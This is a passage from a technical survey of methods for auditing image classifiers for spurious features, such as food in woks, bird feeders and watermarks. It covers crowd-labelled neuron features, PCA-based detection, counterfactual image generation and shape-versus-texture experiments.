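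The mask for the food may also cover some of the pan, because feature maps in a ResNet-50 are coarse and food in a wok is surrounded by metal. One worker who judged feature 895 to be food reported "significant overlap" between the highlighted region and the surface of the wok in the fourth image. Some of the 46-point drop could therefore come from noise on the pan. This is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because noise on the core feature had little effect. However, that feature may respond to a part of the wok that the network hardly uses.

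The project's website, Salient ImageNet, lists the workers' reasons, which make some verdicts look firmer than others. The vote on feature 895 was four to one. A typical reason from the majority was "Red region is on the food, not on the visible edges of wok." The dissenter thought the highlighted region was the wok, "showing its main parts".

Salient ImageNet records a closer vote on feature 2000, three to two. One of the majority wrote, "Food is not a part of wok." In the minority, one worker said the focus was "on the vessel", and the other said it was on "the main dish in the image, which is the main object". The second worker seems to agree that the feature responds to food, and to disagree only about what the label "wok" covers. If one of the majority had voted differently, the 38.5-point drop would have counted as evidence that the network was using a core feature.

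"Recognised by its food" is also too narrow a description of the soup bowls. Salient ImageNet reports that all five workers called feature 840 a separate object, but four of them identified a spoon, a spatula or another utensil, and only one mentioned the contents of the bowl. For "frying pan", Salient ImageNet reports that four of five workers placed feature 1345 outside the pan, and one of those four named food as the focus. The frying pan therefore doesn't contrast clearly with the wok. Both classes may depend on food, perhaps of different kinds, which is consistent with the Activation Atlas.

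### Core and spurious drops averaged over classes

The vessels are among the extreme cases. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, the drop for some spurious feature was at least 20 points larger than the drop for some core feature. Because each class has several features to compare, a few large differences would appear even if the noise test were fairly unreliable.

Noise had little effect on some other classes. The most important feature for "bullet train" was spurious, but adding noise to it meant that only one fewer picture out of 65 was classified correctly. Workers judged another feature spurious for several animals that live in or on water. Noise on that feature lowered accuracy by 41.5 points for "drake" (a male duck), 27.7 for "hippopotamus" and 3.1 for "American coot". The feature ranking comes from the robust model, but the noise test used a standard model, which does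 not necessarily rely on the same spurious features.

Singla and Feizi found that, averaged over classes, noise lowered accuracy by similar amounts whether it was added to core or spurious regions. This held for all four standard networks they tested and at every noise level. They conclude that the networks do not distinguish between an object and its surroundings, which is reasonable because nothing in standard training requires it.

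Another possible explanation is that noise harms these networks wherever it falls. Similar averages would then reflect the effect of noise more than the use of shortcuts. The averages cannot separate the two explanations. The wok comparison separates them somewhat better, because the same amount of noise had very different effects on the food and on the pan.

### Concept maps for all 1,000 classes

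The LENS Project is a website that applies a related idea to every ImageNet class, including "mixing bowl". For each class, it shows up to ten concepts that a ResNet-50 uses, each with an artificial picture of the concept and crops from photographs that activate it. A concept here is a direction in the network's internal feature space and can combine many neurons. Software extracts the concepts without a list of things to look for.

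Each concept's importance score is the percentage it contributes to the summed class scores over all images that the network assigns to the class. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam and latte art, but also a handle, which the project describes as a bias. The network recognises the drink partly by its cup, which is the reverse of recognising a wok by its food.

Concept maps help auditors decide what to test. If food ranked high for "mixing bowl", an auditor would have good reason to look for photographs of empty ones. But according to the LENS Project's *LENS Method*, the concepts come from images that the network has already assigned to the class, so the map for "mixing bowl" omits any empty mixing bowls that the network mislabels. Singla and Feizi's formula has the same limitation. The importance score also measures how much a concept contributes to the class score,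 not whether the label would change without it.

### Neural PCA and the bird feeder

The noise test measures whether a network needs the food to recognise a wok, but not whether food alone can produce the label when there is no wok, which would make food a harmful spurious feature. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for harmful features of this kind, noting that it was still unclear whether those in Salient ImageNet qualified.

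They distinguish two ways a feature can do harm. In the first, a network assigns a class to pictures that contain none of its objects, as when it labels a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". In the second, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". Noodles would be a feature of the second kind if they made a network label a frying pan "wok".

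Neuhaus and colleagues also started from a robust ResNet-50, but they looked for combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For a class k, they multiplied each neuron's output by its weight for that class. This gives a list of contributions, ψ(x), for each image x. The sum of these contributions plus a constant b is the class score. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the lists for all training images of the class. PCA finds the perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which the lists vary most.

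The contribution of component l to the class score is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (projection of ψ(x) − ψ̄ onto vₗ)

where ψ̄ is the average list for the class. The full score is then

score for class k = Σ αₗ(x) + (sum of the entries of ψ̄) + b

In an invented example, the class "wok" has two neurons, one for noodles and one for steam, and b = 0. On average they contribute 3 and 2 to the class score. Noodles and steam tend to appear together, so the first component is v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the second is v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). In one picture the contributions are 7 and 5, a deviation of (4, 3) from the average. Its projection onto v₁ is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, and its projection onto v₂ is 0. The entries of v₁ sum to 1.4, so α₁ = 1.4 × 5 = 7. Adding the average score of 3 + 2 = 5 gives 12, the same as 7 + 5. The first component, which could be called "hot food", accounts for all of this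 picture's deviation from the average.

Using variation instead of the mean changes what the audit can find. A feeder is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%. Because feeders appear in only some of the pictures, they have a modest effect on the average but make the pictures differ a great deal from one another. Salient ImageNet, which ranks neurons by their mean contribution, reports no spurious feature for "hummingbird". Conversely, if nearly every wok in the training set contained food, the presence of food would vary little, and PCA might rank it low.

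Another drawback of using single neurons is that several may respond to the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues found that for "badger", three of the five top neurons in Salient ImageNet's robust model had the same five most activating images. For "groom", four neurons responded most to very similar images, yet crowd workers labelled three as spurious and one as core, mostly by votes of three to two. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about the similar vote on wok feature 2000.

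To select components for inspection, the researchers started with a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. If the result shows a bird feeder and no bird, and the model is confident that it is a hummingbird, the feeder is probably harmful. They did this for the 128 components with the most variation in each class and kept the ten with the most confident results. One researcher then went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these, and after any they disagreed about were removed, 322 components in 233 classes remained. (SpuFix, the researchers' correction method, uses the same decomposition to subtract a component's contribution from the score.) A later version of Salient ImageNet that covers all classes has 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the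 larger number partly to its weaker criteria.

### Real photographs without the object

For the decisive test, the researchers ranked the nine million ordinary photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by how strongly each contained the suspected feature. Among the top 625 that the robust model assigned to the class, they looked for pictures that did not show the object but that three standard classifiers also assigned to the class. The number of such pictures ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car", where the suspected feature was graffiti. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, and many of the 77 showed red flowers instead, so the researchers added feeder pictures from the photo website Flickr. Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the classifiers still classified these pictures as "hummingbird".

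This is better evidence than adding noise to the region a heatmap marks. The photographs are real, the method needs no mask, and the object is absent, so an edit can't have damaged it. The researchers collected such photographs into a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the object.

The dataset cannot show how often classifiers fail, because it includes only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers had already got wrong. The best source on how common such mistakes are is a small check in the supplement to the published version, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). The researchers gathered ten pictures of bird feeders, ten of canals and buildings without a gondola, and ten of US flags without a flagpole, without using any model to filter them. The robust ResNet-50 gave the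 expected wrong label to 6, 8 and 7 of them, respectively. These rates are high, but they come from few pictures and from a model that gets only 57% of the normal ImageNet test set right.

To compare classifiers on the full dataset, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated how often each one gives a real example of a class a higher probability for that class than it gives a picture showing only the spurious feature. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.63. It scored 0.28 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole. Its average is low partly because it was one of the four models used to choose the pictures. A standard ResNet-50 that was not used in the selection scored 0.85.

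A network can score highly and still mislabel many pictures, because the score depends only on the order of the probabilities. One stronger network scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting "quill". It also wrongly labelled every picture of ice hockey players "puck". The researchers' explanation is that the network never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck in ImageNet's own pictures is tiny or out of sight. The error points to a lack of close-up pictures of pucks in the training data.

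Neuhaus and colleagues argue that harmful features are mainly a problem with the training set, because classifiers of different designs share them. This is probably right and fits the puck example. But the dataset includes only pictures on which classifiers agreed, which makes their agreement look higher than it is.

### Whether any kitchen vessel passes the stricter test

The 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, listed in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, include no kitchen vessels such as "wok", "frying pan", "soup bowl", "plate" or "mixing bowl". The list has "pot", but that ImageNet class means a flowerpot, and its spurious feature is trees and bushes. The closest kitchen classes are "stove" and "rotisserie", where the spurious features are fire and a baking oven respectively. Food appears as a spurious feature for another food, with fries triggering "cheeseburger".

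This absence is only weak evidence that food is harmless. The 100 features are a selection from 322, and the other 133 affected classes could include some of the vessels. Food is also hard to test separately. Photographs of bird feeders without birds are easy to find, but cooked food is nearly always in or on something. A fair test for "wok" would use photographs of noodles on a plate or a chopping board, and count how often a classifier predicts "wok". It is hard to think of an equivalent test for soup, because a photograph of soup normally contains a soup bowl.

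The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim about woks than about hummingbirds. A standard ResNet-50 often failed to recognise a full wok when noise obscured the food, so it was relying on the food. None of the four audits shows that food alone would have made the model predict "wok", and none includes a test on photographs of empty woks.

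## Counterfactual images: changing one part and watching the label

An auditor could test a classifier on empty woks by photographing a few, but editing the food out of existing photographs is quicker and keeps the pan, lighting and camera angle the same. If the label then changes, removing the food caused the change, provided the edit altered nothing else. Most objections to counterfactual images concern whether the edit altered something else.

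Some researchers divide a photograph into segments and remove or replace them. The noodle patch in the Activation Atlas was a crude version of this. Others use a generative model, a program that produces realistic pictures, to search for the smallest edit that changes the label.

### Removing segments until the label changes

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, define an explanation as an irreducible set of segments whose removal changes the label. Irreducible means that removing only some of the segments would not change the label. For example, a classifier with only two labels, "wok" and "frying pan", labels an image "wok" when the probability of "wok" is above 0.50. In the invented photograph of a full wok from the discussion of occlusion, removing the noodles lowers that probability to 0.30, so the label changes. With only the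 pan removed, it is 0.70, so the label stays the same. The explanation is therefore the noodles. Removing both also changes the label, but that set is reducible because removing the noodles alone is enough.

The search method SEDC first removes each segment on its own. If no single removal changes the label, it starts from the removal that lowered the score most, tries removing each remaining segment as well, and continues from the best set so far. This helps when either the noodles or the pan alone is enough for the label, because SEDC goes on to remove both. A variant searches for removals that produce a particular new label, so it can explain, for example, why the classifier chose "wok" over "soup bowl".

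In one example, the classifier correctly labelled a photograph "chihuahua". Replacing two segments near the nose with the picture's average colour changed the label to "French bulldog". Vermeire and Martens also computed LRP heatmaps of the same photograph for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball", and could hardly tell the three heatmaps apart. The heatmaps showed where the dog's face was, but not what made the classifier choose "chihuahua" over "French bulldog".

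A heatmap also doesn't show how much of the highlighted area the label depends on. For 100 photographs of cats, Vermeire and Martens removed the segments that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, taking out as many as SEDC had needed to change the label. The label changed in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP, so removing a heatmap's top-ranked regions often leaves the label unchanged. These rates can't be fairly compared with SEDC's, which is 100% by construction.

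The same search can help explain mistakes. When the classifier labelled a beacon as a missile, the explanation included a patch of cloud that looked like an exhaust plume. In a larger test on 2,121 misclassified photographs, removing segments produced the correct label in 86% of cases within a 15-second limit. In some of the failures, the classifier's original label was reasonable. For example, it labelled photographs "desk" when they showed both a desk and a computer mouse, but ImageNet's label was "mouse".

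### What to put in the gap

Removing a segment requires replacing it with something else. Vermeire and Martens point out that blacking out a segment has little effect in a picture that is already dark, and that blurring removes detail but leaves edges and shapes fairly intact. They expect blurring to work when the label depends on details, and averaging to work when it depends on outlines. An auditor who doesn't know what the classifier relies on can't be sure which method to choose.

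In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues object that blurs and random noise, like grey patches, produce pictures unlike the training data. They instead used a generative model to fill the gap with something that fits the surroundings. The resulting attribution maps had fewer stray regions, measured by how much of each map fell outside a box around the object. This measure is as doubtful a standard for finding shortcuts as agreement with people.

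A generative model that fills a gap in an image with whatever usually belongs there has probably learned from photographs with the same imbalances, so it may put food back into the wok.

Chang and colleagues also compared searching for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score with searching for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. The first search produced more artefacts. They suspect this is because an ImageNet classifier can switch to any of 999 other labels, which means that many odd changes can lower the right label's score but few can raise the score of one particular class. This is a reason to distrust methods that count any change of label. If removing the noodles from a full wok changes the label to "frying pan", that is better evidence than a change to "shower cap".

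### Counterfactual Frequency tables

To get beyond single photographs, Hinns and Martens extend the segment search to whole datasets in four steps.

1. A segmentation model divides each photograph into named segments, such as "rock", "tree" or "person".
2. Software edits one segment at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or having a generative model repaint it.
3. The classifier labels the edited picture.
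4. If the label has changed, the software records the name of the segment.

The Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) of a name is the number of times this happens:

CoF(rock) = number of segments named "rock", over all images, whose editing changes the label

Because the method counts names, a tag in the left corner and a tag in the right corner count toward the same total. This avoids SpRAy's difficulty with cues whose position varies between images. But the segmentation model must have a name for the cue. The general-purpose model that Hinns and Martens used has 133 names, and none of them is "watermark".

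Their first test on photographs used Biased Action Recognition, a dataset with six classes of human action. The climbers are all on natural rock in the training pictures and on indoor climbing walls in the test pictures, and the other classes have similar changes of scene. Across all six classes, a simple network got 99.4% of the training pictures right but only 21.4% of the test pictures. Guessing would give about 17% if the classes were equally large. Hinns and Martens don't report accuracy on new pictures with the old backgrounds, so some of the drop could be due to ordinary memorisation.

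They then blurred segments in the training pictures. For the climbing class, rock accounted for 46.2% of label changes, followed by trees at 11.7% and dirt at 6.7%. This pattern fits a rock shortcut, and the researchers found it without using the test pictures. However, 46.2% is a share of the label changes, not the share of climbing pictures whose label changed when rock was blurred. Rock would also rank high simply because nearly every climbing picture contains a lot of it.

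The diving results show how much depends on the choice of edit. Most of the diving pictures were taken underwater, so one would expect the network to use water as a shortcut, yet blurring the water changed the label only twice. Hinns and Martens note that blurring still water may have little effect because it looks much the same afterwards. The low count is therefore not evidence that the network ignores water.

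For rowing boats they therefore used a stronger edit. They had a generative model repaint the water as grass in ImageNet photographs from that class, then ran a standard ResNet-50 on the results. The label changed for 68.8% of the segments named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". In one picture it changed to "tub". People would still recognise a boat on a lawn, so the classifier seems to depend strongly on context.

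But there was no control edit, such as repainting the water as different water, so it is unclear how many labels changed because the water was gone and how many because the repainting damaged the picture. Hinns and Martens show an example where the generative model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text across the grass. They say that such damage is hard to detect automatically, and that it is smallest when the segment is small and the model gets no written instruction. In this test, the segment was usually large, because it was the water around a boat, and the model was given the written instruction "grass".

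### The watermark test and its denominators

In their last experiment, Hinns and Martens planted a shortcut by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures (5% of all the pictures) in a training set of horses and zebras. The classifier they trained to tell the two apart was about 95% accurate on both training and test images. They then used a generative model to paint over the watermarks, and they blurred the other segments. The table shows how often the label changed, calculated in two ways.

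| Segment | Share of all images | Share of cases where the software found the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |

The label depends on the watermark in only about 1.2% of all images, which puts the watermark well behind trees and grass. But only 5% of images have a watermark, and among those the figure is 24.5%, the highest of any feature. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs this second figure because it measures how strongly the classifier depends on the watermark where one is present, and watermarks may be far more common wherever the classifier is used next.

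Even so, someone who didn't already suspect the watermark would not have spotted it from the table. "Watermark" leads "banner" by less than one percentage point, and the two figures come from different edits, painting over and blurring. To find the watermarks, the researchers had to type "watermark" into a segmentation model that searches for whatever the user names.

In a version with watermarks in 25% of the images, spread evenly over the four corners, 29.6% of the watermark label changes came from the bottom left and 22.2% from the bottom right. Hinns and Martens see a possible slight preference for the left side. The four published percentages match 8, 7, 6 and 6 label changes out of 27, so the preference is based on very few images.

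### Why the smallest change is often invisible

Replacing whole segments is too coarse to show that a classifier labels a face "smiling" because of the corners of the mouth, or assigns a bird to a species because of the colour of its throat. A generative model can make finer changes, and nobody has to name the parts in advance.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original picture and x̃ the altered one, and let the classifier's score f be positive for the present label and negative for the other one:

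minimise d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here d measures how different the two pictures are, and M is the set of realistic pictures. Leaving out M leads to trouble, as an invented example shows. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each consists of 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that "wok" leads "frying pan" by 3 points, and that each number affects this lead at a rate of 0.005 points per unit, some upwards and some downwards. Changing every number by 0.004 in the direction that hurts "wok" reduces the lead by

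150,528 × 0.005 × 0.004 ≈ 3.01

and the label changes. A change of 0.004 is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which nobody would notice. As a distance (the square root of the summed squares), the whole edit measures about 1.6. Painting out noodles that cover a quarter of the picture, with a change of 0.3 in each number, measures about 58. A search for the smallest change will therefore choose the invisible noise and leave the noodles alone. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. It does change the label, but it tells a person nothing about woks.

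Most recent methods keep the images realistic with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn random noise into pictures by removing it step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to steer these steps towards the target label with the classifier's gradients. ACE starts with an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful. FastDiME saves time by estimating the finished picture in a single step, but *FiRe* warns that errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

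### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that a counterfactual image needs more than realism and small changes. Even among realistic pictures, a classifier's score has small local dips that don't reflect how it generally behaves, and a search for the nearest label change can end up in one of them. They adapted three requirements from Swartout and Moore's 1993 list for expert systems and built the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) to meet them.

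A counterfactual has fidelity if the change is plausible and the classifier responds strongly to it. SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients. It stops only when the original classifier's score has changed enough.

Understandability means that few meaningful features should change. SCE penalises the total pixel change and restores parts of the original picture after every step. A face halfway between "smiling" and "serious" should get a clearly different mouth, even if a faint mixture of unrelated changes would be smaller.

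Sufficiency means that the explanation must contain enough information to act on. One picture can have many counterfactuals, and a method that stops at the first may miss the shortcut. If a classifier uses a hat, a bow tie and the background, a counterfactual that removes only the hat doesn't show whether the background matters. SCE therefore locks each change after making it, so if one counterfactual removes the bow tie, the next must change something else.

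To test fidelity, the researchers trained another copy of the classifier from a different random start and checked whether each counterfactual also changed the copy's label. Adversarial noise made for one network often fails to change the label given by such a copy. The table shows results for a smile classifier trained on pictures in which a copyright tag was associated with smiling.

| Method | Pictures whose label changed | Of these, share that also changed the copy's label |
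|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% |

DiME often changed the label, but it produced a counterfactual that worked on both networks for only 11% of the pictures. SCE's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the test resembles its own method, which also searches with the help of a copy. On the same task without the tag, SCE changed the label less often than the other three (81%, against 99% or 100%), and ACE passed the copy test slightly more often than SCE. Regardless of which method is best, a label change alone proves little.

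Removing parts of SCE shows what each contributes. In one test, a classifier had learned to use the background in synthetic pictures of a square against a plain background. The full method changed every label, while the version without the smooth copy changed only 2%. Without the diffusion model, the share of counterfactuals that passed the copy test fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

SCE generates several counterfactuals per picture, which can reveal a shortcut that a single one might miss. For a classifier of blond hair, some counterfactuals changed the label by darkening the hair, while others changed it by altering features that make a face look male or female.

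### Edits that change more than intended

If an edit changes both hair colour and apparent gender, an auditor can't tell which change altered the label. Generative models tend to make such combined edits because they learn from photographs in which the features occur together. This is a particular problem for audits, which try to separate features that usually occur together.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to change one feature at a time. They start from a large pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers z, and a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of which ideally stands for one visual concept. An edit moves the picture along one direction:

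new z = old z + δ × vₖ

A diffusion model turns the new numbers back into a picture, and the software checks whether the classifier's label has changed. This needs no gradients and is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods. SCE can separate features only if they occupy different places in the picture, whereas directions can also separate features that overlap, such as the colour and shape of one object.

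The method, called DiDAE, was applied to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. Apart from changes to the cars themselves, the directions that most often changed the label concerned rail tracks, with 40 confirmed changes, and graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars with a different method, and the agreement makes both results more credible. The edited pictures also showed that two of the dictionary's automatic names would mislead an auditor who read only the names. The direction called "tracks" represented a view straight down a receding track rather than rails in general, and the one called "bin" changed the body of the car.

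Compression can also cause unwanted changes. Many generative models work on a compressed version of the picture to save time, and decompressing it can alter parts that should have stayed the same. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) limits the edit to one region, chosen with Grad-CAM, and copies the original pixels everywhere else. For ImageNet pictures, the software keeps the 30% of pixels that score highest for the new label, reduces these to the largest connected patch, and adds a small margin. *MaskDiME* (2026) also limits the edit, using masks derived from the classifier's gradients.

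Restricting the edit to the largest patch keeps the rest of the picture intact, but the counterfactual then cannot reveal anything outside that patch. If a classifier relied on both an animal and a small tag in the corner, the tag would probably fall outside the largest patch, and the counterfactual would change only the animal. The restriction is sensible for producing clean pictures, but it raises the risk of missing shortcuts nobody has thought of.

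In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let users switch named concepts on and off. Their model is designed to respect correlations between features, which should make the pictures look more natural. This could be a disadvantage for an audit, because an empty wok is informative precisely when the woks in the training data contain food.

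The best check on edited pictures is to show them to people. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) asked users to tell edited pictures from real ones, which they found difficult (guessing would score 50%). It also asked whether the true label was still the same, and most users agreed that it was. The second question matters more for finding shortcuts, because a changed prediction exposes a shortcut only when the correct label has stayed the same. If an edit has turned a cat into a dog, a classifier that now predicts "dog" is right.

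For this reason, a counterfactual can be too convincing. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *LeapFactual* that most searches stop as soon as the label changes, so a picture the classifier now labels "6" may not look like a 6 to a person. Their method removes information about the old class from the picture's compressed form and adds information about the new one in small steps. An optional last stage continues after the label has changed, until the picture looks typical of its new class. This stage suits someone who wants to see what a class looks like or to create extra training pictures. But an auditor is looking for pictures that the classifier and a person would label differently, which this stage is designed to remove. Cao and colleagues mention shortcut detection only as future work.

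### From many counterfactuals to one sentence

Even good counterfactuals need interpretation. If a classifier changes its answer when a red metal ball turns brown, it might be detecting red objects, red metal objects, or the absence of brown ones. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) addresses this ambiguity by collecting many counterfactuals and testing the explanations they suggest.

One model generates counterfactual pictures, and a second describes how each differs from its original. A large language model reads all the descriptions and label changes and proposes general rules such as "red objects lead to class 1". Finally, an image editor adds the proposed feature to pictures that lack it and removes it from pictures that have it, and the classifier labels the results.

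GIFT summarises this last test with two numbers. Suppose that 100 pictures contain noodles and 100 do not. Removing the noodles changes 40 labels from "wok" to something else and 2 the other way. Adding noodles changes 20 labels to "wok" and 2 away from it. The first number, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause, counts only the changes that fit the rule:

(40 + 20) / 200 = 30%

The second, the causal concept effect, subtracts the changes that contradict it:

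(40 − 2 + 20 − 2) / 200 = 28%

If the two are close, the feature pushes the label almost entirely in one direction.

Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, using classifiers trained on known rules such as "contains a purple object". Across six rules and two network designs, GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 of 12 cases. In the twelfth, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, and the researchers had to combine them by hand.

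However, even the best true rule had a causal effect of only 71.7%, and "metal object" had just 24.2% in one network. If the classifiers and the edits were perfect, every true rule would score 100%, because each edit would change the label. Much of the shortfall probably comes from edits that failed to add or remove the intended feature. A low score in a real audit is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

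Intervening on features is still better than looking for correlations. In a classifier that sorts faces into "old" and "young", a receding hairline was more closely associated with the label "old" than glasses were, but adding or removing glasses had a causal effect of 11.5%, compared with 2.0% for the hairline. Combinations of features had larger effects than single features. The strongest combination, glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes, had an effect of 26.8%.

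The hardest test used a classifier that decides from a photograph of a street whether a car can turn right. Its developers had trained it to answer "no" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane. GIFT's strongest explanation was "dense traffic", with a causal effect of 51%, followed by "dense traffic in left lane" with 45%. GIFT listed the planted bias, but someone still had to notice that traffic in the left lane is not a sensible reason not to turn right.

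In an earlier user study of the same classifier, participants who saw only the pictures and the classifier's answers did not identify the bias, while 65% of those who saw counterfactual pictures did. Language models asked to guess possible biases without seeing counterfactuals also missed it.

GIFT explains one black box by using several others, including an image generator, a captioning model, a language model and an image editor. The final test catches many of their errors, since an invented rule will usually fail it, but it cannot catch errors in the editing itself. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the edits leave other features mostly unchanged.

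### Searching a list of possible features

*Explaining in Diffusion*, by Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, introduces DiffEx, which works in the opposite direction by starting with a list of features and testing each one. A model that handles both pictures and text uses a few examples to write the list as a hierarchy, for instance from "beak" to "beak shape" to "hooked". An image editor then applies the features to a set of pictures, and DiffEx measures how much each feature changes the average class score. Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps only the most influential features at each level and explores their subtypes.

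Adding a collar to a picture raised a cat-and-dog classifier's score for "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suspect that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures, which would make cats with collars a coverage gap, but they did not count the collars. In other tests, removing caviar from a dish raised its score for fast food, and adding a tractor or a dirt road to a place raised its score for rural. Whether the tractor is a shortcut depends on the task, since tractors are a reasonable sign of the countryside.

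In a user study on bird images, people identified the feature in question 88.4% of the time with DiffEx's edited pictures and 53% with Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Part of this difference arises because many of the features were colours and textures, which a heatmap cannot show. Users gave the edits lower ratings for how well they left other features unchanged than for overall quality.

DiffEx can only find features that are on its list. A list for pets would naturally include a collar, but it might omit a copyright tag or a strip of copied sky along the border. Language models failed to guess the left-lane bias, which suggests that this is a serious limit for unexpected shortcuts. Searches that start from the classifier's behaviour, such as SCE and the first stage of GIFT, have a better chance of finding them, although their results take more work to interpret.

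## Experiments that separate shape, texture and background

If a network stops recognising woks when noise covers the food, it may be poor at using shape in general, or it may only have learned a bad rule for woks. More photographs of empty woks would help with the second problem but not much with the first. To tell the two apart, researchers have separated shape from surface texture, and objects from their backgrounds, across many classes.

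### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Their best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of "tabby cat" and the repainted one a 63.9% probability of "Indian elephant". Neither of its next two guesses for the repainted picture was a cat.

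The full set has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 everyday categories. Four networks had classified all the source pictures correctly, so they knew both the shapes and the textures. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer, while other answers, such as "truck", are excluded. Shape bias is the percentage of the remaining answers that match the shape. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

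Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The network's design was unchanged, so the standard ResNet-50's preference for texture must have come largely from its training data. Texture is often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them. A network of this kind did so for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures.

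### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this design. First, the texture in the images also carries colour and pieces of outline. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

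Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs, removed one cue at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained. A smoothing filter reduced the texture but kept strong edges. Shuffling the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid broke up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people did the same task. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

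| | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while the 6-by-6 shuffle reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

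The comparison is somewhat biased against texture. The researchers measured that a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, as they acknowledge. The 3-by-3 shuffle hardly affected people, so it is a weak test of whether anyone needs the overall outline.

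### What the two experiments disagree about

Cue conflict measures which cue a network follows when two disagree, and suppression measures whether it can still classify images correctly when one is removed. A network can favor texture in conflicts and still do well without it. Suppose a network gives an animal 3 points if the skin or fur matches and 2 points if the outline matches, then chooses the animal with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network follows texture in every conflict and its shape bias is zero. But smoothing away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat leaves "cat" with 2 points and every other animal with none, so accuracy doesn't fall.

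For the wok classifier, a frying pan full of noodles is a cue-conflict test and an empty wok is a suppression test. A classifier could mislabel the pan as a wok and still recognize the empty wok.

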